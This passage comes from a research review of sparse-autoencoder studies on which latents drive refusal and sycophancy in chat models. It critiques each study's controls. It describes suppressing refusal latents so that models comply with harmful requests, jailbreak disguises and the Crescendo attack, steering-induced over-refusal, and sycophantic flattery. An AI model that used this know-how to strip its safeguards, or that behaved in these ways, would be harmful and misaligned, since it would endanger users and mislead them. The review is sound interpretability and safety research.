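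Even the pairwise overlaps may be inflated. An SAE activates few latents at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that were never active on either set of prompts. These would all score zero, and the lists could share them just because the software breaks ties in the same order each time. The overlap among the ten latents used for steering would be more informative.

Joad and colleagues also had a language model describe the most important latents, and some of the descriptions changed with the data. One latent was labelled "Malware and doxxing requests" when the examples came from a benchmark of criminal requests, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" when they came from requests that the model can't fulfil. The latent may respond to something common to both, or the labels may mostly reflect the topics of the examples. Either way, two kinds of refusal could share a latent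 that has no single clear meaning.

### Refusing questions the model can't answer

All of these directions came from contrasts with harmless prompts that the model answered. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) instead compared refusals with wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, refused 147, and gave confident wrong answers to the other 402. Many of the questions were about events after its training data ended, and most of the refusals began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

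Kazei looked for a refusal direction in three ways. The first was a linear probe that separated refusals from wrong answers. The second was the decoder direction of latent 2191 in a public SAE, which Kazei chose because it ranked highly on several measures of association with refusal. The third was a vector optimised to make the model begin its reply with words that typically open a refusal, such as "As".

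The probe direction and the latent were 81 degrees apart, and even the closest pair, the latent and the optimised vector, were 50 degrees apart. Yet adding any of these directions made the model open with a refusal phrase on questions it had answered wrongly. The table gives the percentage of 201 such questions on which this happened. The size of the added vector is relative to the typical length of the activation.

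| Direction added | Push of 0.12 | Push of 0.30 | Push of 0.46 | Push of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 22 | 35 | 45 | 92 |
| Latent 2191 | 40 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Optimised | 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Latent 2191 reconstructs the probe direction very poorly. Its cosine with that direction is 0.16, which leaves 97% of the squared length unexplained. But it was better than the probe direction at producing refusal openings. A latent's cosine with one refusal direction is therefore not enough to tell whether the latent affects refusal.

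In a smaller test with 30 questions, the opening often didn't lead to a refusal. Only about 30% of the steered replies were refusals, and in many others the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then gave a wrong answer. When Kazei left the activations alone and forced the reply to begin with "As", 37% of the replies were refusals. The pushes therefore seem to work mainly by setting the first word.

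That is unsurprising, because Kazei inserted the vectors after the last layer, where only the conversion into token probabilities remains. Arditi and colleagues had excluded the last layers from their search for this reason, so none of Kazei's three vectors would have qualified as a refusal direction by their criteria.

### Latents for tone and stock phrases

Kazei also used the SAE to examine the probe direction. The latents most associated with it relate to how refusals are worded. Latent 2191 promotes "as" and its variants. Others promote formal words such as "hereby" and "respectfully", polite words such as "Please", first-person words, or apologies such as "Sorry". The latent that best distinguished refusals from wrong answers was active on 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers. Kazei interprets it as hedging about the present moment.

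A latent could be associated with refusal without determining the model's wording. The apology latent was active on 97% of refusals, though the model never opened with an apology. When Kazei added the latent's decoder direction, none of 60 replies began with "Sorry" or "Oops".

Kazei concludes that only latent 2191 produces the refusal opening. This conclusion is too strong, because the strongest push along the apology latent made 13 of 30 replies begin with "There", the model's second most common refusal opening. Kazei also argues that the probe direction works through its small component along latent 2191. Adding the probe direction without that component would test this.

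The SAE may also have missed part of the direction. Its developers trained it on the base version of the model, and it explained only half of the variance in the chat model's activations at this point. Kissane and colleagues' results suggest that the training text, which was general here too, may matter more than the mismatch between models. An SAE can learn about words such as "As" and "hereby" from any text, so it may represent the style of a refusal better than the reason for it.

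It is unclear how far these findings apply to harmful requests, since Kazei didn't compare the two kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared them in six models, using 213 sets of prompts matched for topic and wording. The mean-difference directions for refusing unanswerable and unsafe questions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. That layer was in the first half of each network, well before where Kazei intervened. By the same arithmetic as before, each direction leaves 37 to 51% of the other's squared length unexplained, so latents that rebuilt one direction perfectly could still miss much of the other.

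## Do single refusal latents control refusal?

Cosine similarities can't show whether a latent affects the model's behavior, so researchers also change latents while the model runs and count the refusals. Amplifying a single well-chosen latent makes chat models refuse more, but it can badly damage their other abilities. Kissane and colleagues reduced refusals in one small Qwen model by ablating a single decoder direction, but in other models researchers have mostly had to suppress many latents at once.

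The usual intervention is clamping, which sets a latent's strength to a constant c. If the experimenter keeps the SAE error, clamping latent i changes the activation to

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the latent's normal strength and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Setting c to 0 ablates the latent, which does nothing on tokens where the latent is already inactive. Ablating the decoder direction, as Kissane and colleagues did, changes the activations on those tokens too. With a large c, clamping adds nearly the same vector at every token, because the latent is inactive on most of them. It is then much like steering with the decoder direction.

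### A latent chosen from one refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested clamping in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after the sixth layer. To find candidates, they recorded which latents were active while the model refused one request for a manual on making petrol bombs. Fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped candidates to a high value on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. Several latents increased refusals, and latent 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

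A latent can be active during a refusal without causing it. Latent 216, from the same list, made the model discuss Western philosophy in reply to unrelated prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares ways of predicting the effect of ablating a latent. Predictions based on gradients had the right sign far more often than those based on probes. Testing each candidate directly, as O'Brien and colleagues did, avoids the need for such predictions but is practical only for short lists.

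The table shows the effects of clamping latent 22373 to two values and of a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety. XSTest's safe prompts resemble harmful ones. The last two rows give accuracy on exam questions and math word problems.

| Measure (%) | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
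| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 55.2 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

Clamping the latent to 10 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 32 points and of safe ones by 35. The latent therefore makes refusal more likely in general and does little to help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Clamping it to 12 also gave some protection against Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. The attack's average success rate fell from 56% to 33%, though the system prompt lowered it more, to 29%.

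### Why accuracy fell

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals didn't cause the loss of accuracy. They also added the SAE error back, which rules out poor reconstruction as the cause. On MMLU, where guessing among four options would score 25%, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other.

They suggest that refusal latents may be entangled with general abilities, but their control experiment supports a simpler explanation. Clamping itself may be enough to disrupt the model, because it adds a large vector at every token, whether or not the prompt is related to the latent. Clamping the philosophy latent could reduce accuracy even more than clamping the refusal latent, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

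A repeat in Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar trade-off. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80%, but refusals of safe ones rose from 3% to 12% and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. The paper also reports that Llama refused 60.65% of the safe XSTest prompts. This is probably a copying error, because the GSM8K score in the same row is also 60.65%, and no whole number of XSTest's 250 safe prompts gives that percentage.

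These experiments show that a latent can cause refusals. They don't show that the model needs it to refuse, which requires suppressing it.

### Separate latents for harm and refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) suppressed latents in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using public SAEs trained on the base models. For each prompt, they selected a small set of latents that were close to the refusal direction and had a large estimated effect on the first word of the reply. Suppressing these sets made the models answer harmful requests. The researchers treated the effect of ablating the refusal direction itself as the upper limit on what suppressing such a set could achieve.

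Neither criterion was reliable alone. Latents chosen only for closeness to the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma, and latents chosen only for their effect on the first word mostly did poorly. Yeo and colleagues found the sets using the same prompts they tested them on, so the results show that small effective sets exist, but not that one set works for new requests.

Yeo and colleagues then built one set of latents for each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's set. Suppressing these shared latents stopped more refusals than suppressing a category's remaining latents, even on requests from that category. They therefore call the shared latents refusal latents and the others harm latents.

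If recognising harm leads to refusal, suppressing the harm latents should weaken the refusal latents. Yeo and colleagues tested this at the template markers after the request, where the refusal latents are most active. They also measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as most refusals do. As a control, they suppressed a random set 100 times as large.

| Model | Latents suppressed | Fall in refusal latents' activation | Fall in probability of "I" |
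|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

The harm latents clearly affect refusal, but perhaps not because they represent harm. Yeo and colleagues chose them for their closeness to the refusal direction, so suppressing them also removes some of that direction. This alone could weaken the refusal latents in later layers. Random latents don't control for this, because few are close to the direction. A better control would use unrelated latents that are equally close. The labels are also uncertain, since a latent shared by all seven categories could represent harm in general.

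The first word is an imperfect measure of refusal too, since Kazei found that many replies with a refusal opening don't become refusals.

Yeo and colleagues also examined harmful requests disguised as harmless ones, comparing each with a plain version that the model refused. When the disguise worked, the refusal latents were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than on the plain version. The harm latents were 49% less active in Gemma and 10% less active in Llama. The disguises weakened both signals in Gemma, but Llama's result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal strong.

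### Latents that take over when others are removed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied the same two models with 861 harmful requests. They found sets of latents whose removal made Llama comply with 70% of the requests and Gemma with 33%. Removing equally many random active latents had almost no effect. Across all requests, the sets contained 110 different latents in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

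Many of these latents, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues left them out of the ablation, it worked on fewer requests, even though ablating an inactive latent should change nothing. The number fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

One explanation is the hydra effect, in which some latents are backups that become active only after the experimenter removes others. Suppose latent A normally has an activation of 1, a later latent B has an activation of 1 − A, and the model refuses if A + B is 1. Removing A raises B from 0 to 1, so the model still refuses.

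| Latents ablated | Strength of A | Strength of B | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | 0 | No |

Anyone who tested A and B separately would conclude that neither affects refusal, although together they control it completely. A failed ablation can therefore mean that the model doesn't use the latent, that a backup replaced it, or that the SAE missed part of the signal.

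Amplification doesn't have this problem, because a backup can't cancel a refusal that the experimenter adds. This may explain why O'Brien and colleagues caused refusals so easily. When Prakash and colleagues adapted the first step of that selection method and ablated the latents it found, at most 10% of the requests succeeded in Gemma and 7% in Llama.

In Llama, though, the supposed backups may have little to do with refusal. After the ablation, 74% of them became active on template tokens, nearly always on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, so the backups active there can't be responding to the request's harmfulness. The ablation may instead have disturbed an activation that can affect all later tokens. Yeo and colleagues had excluded this marker from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large.

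The evidence is stronger in Gemma, because the backup latents became active on a wider range of tokens. Amplifying them on the opening marker also made Gemma describe meditation as "potentially harmful" and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced only garbled text containing the word "no".

Even a successful set of latents doesn't readily explain a refusal. Judging by automatically generated descriptions, most of the latents in both models concern programming or punctuation, and only some concern harm or violence. Prakash and colleagues also labelled Llama's latents by the kinds of harmful request that activate them. Human annotators who saw the descriptions and the text that most activated each latent agreed with these labels only 13% of the time.

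### Latents upstream of the refusal direction

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, investigated what makes a model write the refusal direction in the first place. In Gemma-2-2b-it, they measured the component along the refusal direction at layer 15, at the last token before the reply. They then computed its gradient g with respect to the activations at layer 5, which gives the small change at layer 5 that would raise the later component fastest. Each layer-5 latent received the score

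score = sum over the prompt's tokens of g · d

where d is the latent's decoder direction. A high score means that adding the latent should push the model towards refusal.

They applied this to three requests that Gemma normally answers, about hugging a person, testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and getting a client to pay for a service. The highest-scoring latents mostly corresponded to harmful readings of the request. They included sexual content and domination for the hugging request, death and infectious disease for the bacterium request, and scams and concealment for the payment request. The lowest-scoring latents for the hugging request included greetings and farewells.

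Adding one of the high-scoring latents to the prompt's tokens, but not the reply's, usually made Gemma refuse for a reason that matched the latent. With the scam latent, Gemma responded to the question about payment by saying it would not explain how to scam people. With the refusal direction, it refused to answer the same question but called payment for a service "a legitimate business practice". The early latent seems to change how the model interprets the request, whereas the refusal direction makes it decline without changing the interpretation as much. This resembles the distinction Zhao and colleagues drew between harmfulness and refusal.

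The score doesn't depend on whether a latent is active, so the experiment shows which latents can trigger refusal, not which ones trigger it on real harmful requests. Lee, Breck and Arditi suspect that their method would work less well on requests the model already refuses, because the refusal component may already be near its maximum. They wrote the three prompts by hand and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. One reader pointed out that the reasons in the replies are weak evidence by themselves, because a model may begin to refuse and only then produce a justification. The measurements at layer 15 don't have this weakness, and they show that the top latents for the hugging prompt had a much larger effect than random ones.

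### Old latents with new triggers

Several of these experiments used SAEs trained on base models, yet those SAEs contained latents that affect refusal in chat models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose that chat training creates few new latents and mostly alters when existing ones become active.

Researchers trained an SAE on the base version of Gemma-2-2B and applied it to the base and chat versions. For each version, they listed the 64 latents whose activation rose most from harmless to harmful requests. Only five latents were on both lists. For each list, they then combined the latents' decoder directions, using non-negative weights, to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

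The combination from the chat model's list had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and the one from the base model's list had 0.34. Their effects on the chat model differed much more. Ablating the chat-list combination reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, much like ablating the refusal direction itself, while ablating the base-list combination reduced it to about 70%. Adding the chat-list combination made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests, while adding the base-list combination made it refuse fewer than 5%.

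A cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained, but the ablation evidently worked without that part.

Chat training may not fully explain the small overlap between the lists. Galichin and colleagues recorded the chat model's activations at the last marker of its template and the base model's at a line break, so some latents may differ because the tokens do. Running the base model with the chat template would help separate the two explanations. An SAE trained only on the base model also can't show whether chat training created new directions, which could be in the 74% that the latents missed. Refusal may not be new to the chat model either, since Kissane and colleagues found that the larger Gemma 2 9B already refuses some harmful requests before chat training.

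### Tests from 2026

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested two sets of 250 latents in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The first set was more active on harmful requests than on ordinary questions. The second was more active on questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is, than on ordinary questions. Ablating the first set reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the second set reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

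The effects were fairly specific, but each test used only 10 to 20 prompts. Khindkar and Povarova also ablated the latents at only one layer, so later layers could have restored the signal, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer. The fall to 35% comes from a phrase-based classifier. A language model classified 90% of the same replies as refusals or evasions, so the fall is mostly a change in wording.

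Clamping the 250 latents in the harm set to the strength they usually have on harmful requests made Gemma refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions, while clamping random latents caused no refusals. Gemma declined to explain how to learn Spanish, for example, because learning a language is "potentially dangerous". The low refusal rate at this natural strength suggests that the much larger effects of single latents depend on unusually strong steering.

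He and colleagues tested single latents from their Qwen3 SAEs, which they trained on educational web pages. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they chose a latent from one example of a refusal. They then added its decoder direction at every token except the first. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained a stock refusal phrase. The mixed set combines harmful requests from several benchmarks with ordinary instructions.

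| Prompts | Qwen3-1.7B, no steering | Qwen3-1.7B, steered | Qwen3-4B, no steering | Qwen3-4B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 59.5 | 76.0 | 68.5 | 95.0 |
| XSTest, safe | 4.4 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 51.6 |
| WildGuard, unsafe | 26.3 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 54.9 |
| WildGuard, safe | 4.3 | 18.3 | 4.4 | 30.7 |
| Mixed set, unsafe | 41.7 | 66.7 | 76.0 | 93.0 |
| Mixed set, safe | 0.9 | 10.6 | 0.8 | 28.5 |

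An SAE therefore doesn't need to be trained on chat data to contain a latent that can induce refusals, although that latent may not resemble the refusal direction. He et al. used the refusal direction only to choose the layer. They didn't steer with it, so we can't tell from their results whether the latent works better or worse than the direction.

In Qwen3-4B, steering with a random latent as a control reduced refusals of the unsafe prompts in the mixed set from 76.0% to 1.2%. Steering that didn't disrupt the model would have left the rate roughly unchanged, so this steering was probably strong enough to disrupt it. The chosen latent still raised refusals, which is good evidence that its direction matters. But counting stock phrases can't distinguish a coherent refusal from a damaged reply that contains "I'm sorry". With stronger steering, even the chosen latent reduced refusals of unsafe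 prompts to nearly zero.

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured coherence separately. They gave Qwen3.5-4B-Base harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, which they had revised until the model answered most of them. Steering with refusal latents, using a method adapted from O'Brien and colleagues, reduced harmful replies from 90.3% to 65.0%. However, coherent refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 2.3%, while degenerate text rose from 0.3% to 19.0%. Counting only harmful replies would have made some of this damage look like safety. This was a hard test for refusal latents, because a base model has had no chat training to strengthen its refusals.

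Ding and colleagues got better results by also suppressing the latents that supported the harmful reply the model had begun to write. Harmful replies fell to 26.3%, coherent refusals rose to 63.7%, and only 2.7% of replies were degenerate. Suppression alone mostly produced safe replies that weren't refusals, and amplification alone left many harmful replies. But the combination reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 40.0% to 35.1%, and increased over-refusal. Both effects nearly disappeared when a separate latent-based detector turned on the steering only for prompts that looked harmful. In that version, the detector determines which requests to refuse, and the steered latents only help produce the refusal.

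## Which latents track sycophancy, and does changing them affect refusal?

Several groups have found latents that change how sycophantic a model is. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether a model that is less eager to please also refuses harmful requests more readily. They greatly reduced the sycophancy that models learned in training, but refusals of plain harmful requests didn't consistently increase.

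### A latent for praise

In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One latent was most active on flattering dialogue, such as "You are a generous and gracious man." The researchers clamped it to five times its highest observed strength and told Claude they had invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude called the user "an unmatched genius", whereas without clamping it had replied that the saying was old and well known.

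This example shows that the latent can cause flattery, but not that it contributes to Claude's ordinary sycophantic replies. The steered reply also accepted the false claim about who invented the saying, so it contained both praise and agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues later found that these two behaviors have separate directions in other models.

### Finding latents by label or by probe

The simplest way to find more such latents is to search their published descriptions. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched the latent descriptions for three open models for "sycophantic" and kept the closest matches. Some had fitting labels, such as "insincerity or flattery", but others had labels such as "Democratic" and "fans".

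They then tracked these latents while the models reasoned about questions that came with a suggested answer. The latents' activity fell sharply in the first half of the chain of thought when reasoning led a model away from the suggestion, but fell less or rose when the model ended up accepting it. Feng and colleagues didn't change the latents, so this is only a correlation. Because the latents' labels are so loose, the activity may just reflect how much the text discusses the suggestion.

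In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a probe, which doesn't depend on descriptions. They trained it on SAE latents from several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to distinguish sycophantic replies from independent ones. They then passed the probe's weights through the SAE decoder to get a weight for each entry of the vector that enters an MLP. About 3% of the entries accounted for 20% of the total weight. They call these entries neurons and fine-tuned only the MLP weights connected to them, using non-sycophantic answers as examples. The table shows how often the models preferred the sycophantic answer to a neutral one.

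| Questions about | 2B before (%) | 2B after (%) | 9B before (%) | 9B after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues state that sycophancy fell on all three sets, but it rose on political questions in both models. The drops in the smaller model are ambiguous, because choosing at random between two answers would also give 50%. Selecting entries with an ordinary probe, without an SAE, produced the same pattern. They didn't fine-tune a random 3% of entries for comparison, so it's unclear whether the choice of entries mattered.

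### Latents for addressing someone

Chat training turns a model that continues text into one that replies to somebody. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, proposed that this shift is a source of sycophancy. They looked for latents that track whether the model is addressing someone, using three contrasts:

- the model's own chat template against unfamiliar templates
- an instruction to respond to the user against an instruction to continue a text
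- an opinion that the user holds against the same opinion held by someone the user knows

For each contrast, they took the latent most strongly associated with addressing someone and the latent most strongly associated with the opposite. They chose the latents without sycophancy data but used some to set the steering strength. The table shows the effect of adding each latent from the second contrast to the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Validation is the rate at which the model validated the writers of posts about personal conflicts minus the rate at which human respondents did, in percentage points. Other people had judged all these writers to be in the wrong.

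| Model and latent added | Correct answers abandoned (%) | Excess validation | Turn of first change of stance in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 75.5 | 50.2 | 3.18 |
| Gemma, "respond" | 85.1 | 81.0 | 2.39 |
| Gemma, "continue" | 73.5 | 41.2 | 3.76 |
| Llama, none | 72.1 | 50.0 | 2.77 |
| Llama, "respond" | 75.4 | 62.3 | 2.17 |
| Llama, "continue" | 67.0 | 25.4 | 3.46 |

Across all latents and benchmarks, 58 of 60 changes in Gemma and 54 of 60 in Llama were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. Llama's total counts one latent twice because two contrasts selected it. In the base models, none of 32 changes in Gemma and 4 of 32 in Llama met both criteria.

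Sun and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthens the link between addressing someone and sycophancy. However, they steered the chat models much more strongly, which may partly explain why the effects in the base models were weak. In Gemma, they added the "respond" latent at ten times the strength in the chat version as in the base version. In Llama, they used a strength of 1 for every latent in the base version and strengths of up to 20 in the chat version.

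A second experiment used the same latent in the chat and base versions of each model. Adding it raised Gemma's rate of agreeing with a wrong exam answer by 36 points in the chat version and 3 in the base version. Llama's rate hardly changed in either version. On the posts about personal conflicts, steering had a larger effect in the chat version than in the base version of both models.

They also tested whether ablating the addressing latent weakened a sycophancy latent in a later layer. In most cases, the ablation weakened it more in the chat models. But they had chosen the exam-question version of that sycophancy latent by contrasting the replies "Yes" and "No" to users who were always wrong, so it could simply represent the word "Yes".

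Random latents had little effect on most benchmarks, which supports the conclusion that the results in the table are specific to the latents tested. In the debates, however, random latents had a larger effect than Llama's template latent at the same strength. They moved the first change of stance up from turn 3.35 to turn 2.22, while the template latent moved it up only from 2.77 to 2.63.

### One latent from 1,400 pairs of replies

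Wang, Zou and Wu chose a latent using sycophantic replies themselves. They studied three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters, using public SAEs. Each model answered the same prompts under instructions to be sycophantic and under instructions to be independent. The prompts covered seven situations:

- bad plans
- requests for emotional validation
- false factual premises
- faulty reasoning
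- questionable actions
- biased judgements
- harmful requests

With 200 prompts for each situation, there were 1,400 pairs of replies per model. For every reply, they looked at the first 128 tokens and averaged each latent's five strongest activations, so that longer replies wouldn't score higher just for having more tokens. If s is this average for latent j, the latent's score is

score(j) = average over pairs of [s(sycophantic reply) − s(independent reply)]

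They kept the latent with the highest score in each model. To check that a few extreme pairs hadn't determined the choice, they counted how often it ranked among the 50 latents with the largest differences within a pair. It did so in 47.7% of pairs in the smallest model and 78.0% in the largest.

They then steered with the latent's decoder direction on 350 new prompts, half of which included a request to take the user's side. An AI judge classified a reply as sycophantic if it contained excessive flattery or validation, so the results are weaker evidence about agreement with false claims. In the 2B model, adding the direction made 128 of 146 independent replies sycophantic (87.7%). Subtracting it at the same strength made only 109 of 190 sycophantic replies independent (57.4%).

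Refusal latents show a similar asymmetry. Amplifying one often causes refusals, but suppressing one rarely prevents them. Other latents may still produce sycophantic replies when an experimenter suppresses the chosen one. Both percentages are probably somewhat too high as estimates of the latent's effect, because the models sampled their replies with some randomness and a few replies would have changed category on a second attempt without steering.

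### Adding the latent during training

Steering changes a model's behavior only while it is applied. To change the model itself, Wang, Zou and Wu adapted a method from *Persona Vectors*, which adds a trait's direction during training so that the model learns less of the trait. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic replies and 1,000 ordinary ones while adding β times the latent's direction, d, at every position that predicts a token of the reply. When β was positive, the model tested without this addition was less sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning, even though adding the same direction to a trained model makes it more sycophantic.

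This happens because training changes the weights only enough to supply what the activations still lack. Suppose the coordinate along d starts at 0 and must reach 10 to produce the sycophantic replies. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply 10. If the experimenter adds 6 throughout training, the weights need to supply only 4, which is what remains after training. If the experimenter adds −6, the weights have to supply 16.

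In practice, weights also resist change. Wang, Zou and Wu model this by minimising

(w/2)(a + β − a†)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²

where a is the coordinate that the weights supply, a₀ is its starting value, a† is the value that the replies call for, w is the pull of the training data and ρ is the resistance. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the solution shifts by

−βw / (w + ρ)

This is the full −6 from the example when there is no resistance, and −3 when w equals ρ. They present this as a simplified account, and a real network could compensate along other directions.

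The results fit the prediction. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 35B model gave sycophantic replies to 345 of 400 new prompts. With β set to 5, it gave 131, a relative reduction of 62.0%. The same setting lowered the rate by 43.0 percentage points in the 2B model. Modest negative values of β made the models more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did.

To test whether the choice of latent mattered, they repeated the training with three random latents in each model. The table gives the sycophancy rate after training with a negative β minus the rate after training with a positive β of the same size, averaged over sizes of 1, 2 and 5.

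| Model | Chosen latent | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 36.8 | 1.2, 0.5, −5.8 |
| 9B | 6.5 | 0.8, −1.1, 0.2 |
| 35B | 41.0 | −6.0, 15.0, −14.5 |

The chosen latent had the largest effect in every model, though the effect was small in the 9B model. At higher strengths, however, random latents reduced sycophancy in the 35B model at least as much as the chosen latent did. Lower sycophancy after strong injection is therefore not evidence that the latent represents sycophancy, because almost any large disturbance during training might interfere with learning. The reversal at low strength is better evidence, but it depends on three random latents and one training seed, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

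### Refusal of plain harmful requests

Wang, Zou and Wu tested the fine-tuned models on 296 harmful requests. In the 35B model, the setting that reduced sycophancy by 62.0% raised refusals only from 237 to 242, a relative increase of 2.1%. Random latents could increase refusals as much as the chosen latent did, or more.

The other models didn't improve on this test. In the 2B model, refusals fell by 7.1 percentage points while sycophancy fell by 43.0. The 9B model needed a β of 40 for a substantial drop in sycophancy, and its refusals declined slightly. Negative injection made all three models more sycophantic, but refusals stayed close to their level after ordinary fine-tuning.

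This is fairly good evidence against a simple link between the two behaviours, especially since the choice of latent should have made a link easier to find. The seven situations included harmful requests, where the sycophantic replies were meant to comply and the independent ones to hold back, so the latent might have partly represented compliance itself.

The one large exception was the 2B model with β set to 10, which produced 224 refusals, compared with 124 after ordinary fine-tuning. Setting β to 5 had reduced refusals, and Wang, Zou and Wu don't explain the reversal. They measured refusal only after training, so the experiment doesn't show how suppressing the latent while the model is answering would affect refusals.

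### Harmful requests with added pressure

Sycophancy might matter more when the user makes clear that a refusal would be unwelcome. Wang, Zou and Wu therefore added a short passage to each harmful request that expressed praise, trust, dependence or disappointment, and urged the model to comply. The table gives the percentage of requests refused. The last row for each model uses a β of 10, 80 or 30, in order of model size.

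| Model and training | Plain requests | Requests with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | 41.9 | 65.2 |
| 2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| 2B, with the latent | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| 9B, base | 87.2 | 90.9 |
| 9B, ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| 9B, with the latent | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| 35B, base | 88.9 | 91.9 |
| 35B, ordinary fine-tuning | 80.4 | 64.2 |
| 35B, with the latent | 85.8 | 90.5 |

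Fine-tuning on sycophantic replies made all three models refuse less under pressure. Adding the latent during training recovered 57% of the loss in the 9B model and 95% in the 35B model, and the 2B model refused more than its base version. The improvement also holds among requests that both fine-tuned versions of a model refused without pressure. The 35B model had 235 such requests. Under pressure, its ordinarily fine-tuned version complied with 54 that the version trained with the latent refused, and the reverse never happened.

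However, all the base models refused more often with the added passages than without, so the passages didn't work purely as pressure to comply. Telling a model not to refuse may make a request look more suspicious, and fine-tuning on sycophantic replies may have weakened that reaction as well as making the model more compliant.

It's also uncertain whether the recovery depends on the sycophancy latent. Wang, Zou and Wu describe these settings as exploratory and don't report a test with random latents under pressure. The injections in the two larger models were also much stronger than in the low-strength comparison where the chosen latent clearly stood out. The simplest explanation is that any strong injection keeps a model from learning much from the sycophantic replies, and so keeps it closer to its base version. This could account for the recovery in the two larger models, but not for the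 2B model refusing more than its base version.

### Can latents rebuild a sycophancy direction?

None of these studies measured how much of a dense sycophancy direction a dictionary can rebuild. They selected latents and mostly tested the effects of changing them. Those effects can't show how much of the direction a latent rebuilds, since Kazei's refusal latent produced refusal openings even though it rebuilt almost none of the probe direction.

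In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer by using an SAE to edit a dense sycophancy vector. They computed the vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 50 pairs of multiple-choice answers, using contrastive activation addition. On average, 108 latents were more active on the sycophantic answers than on the others. A language model, given descriptions of these latents, classified only 8 as relevant to sycophancy.

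They then subtracted a combination of the 100 latents judged irrelevant and added 12 latents that had relevant descriptions but weren't among the original 108. The table shows how often each version of the vector produced sycophantic replies to 50 open-ended questions.

| Steering | Sycophantic replies (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Dense vector | 20 |
| Dense vector minus irrelevant latents | 24 |
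| Dense vector plus relevant latents | 30 |
| Both changes | 34 |
| Selected latents only, by an earlier method | 4 |

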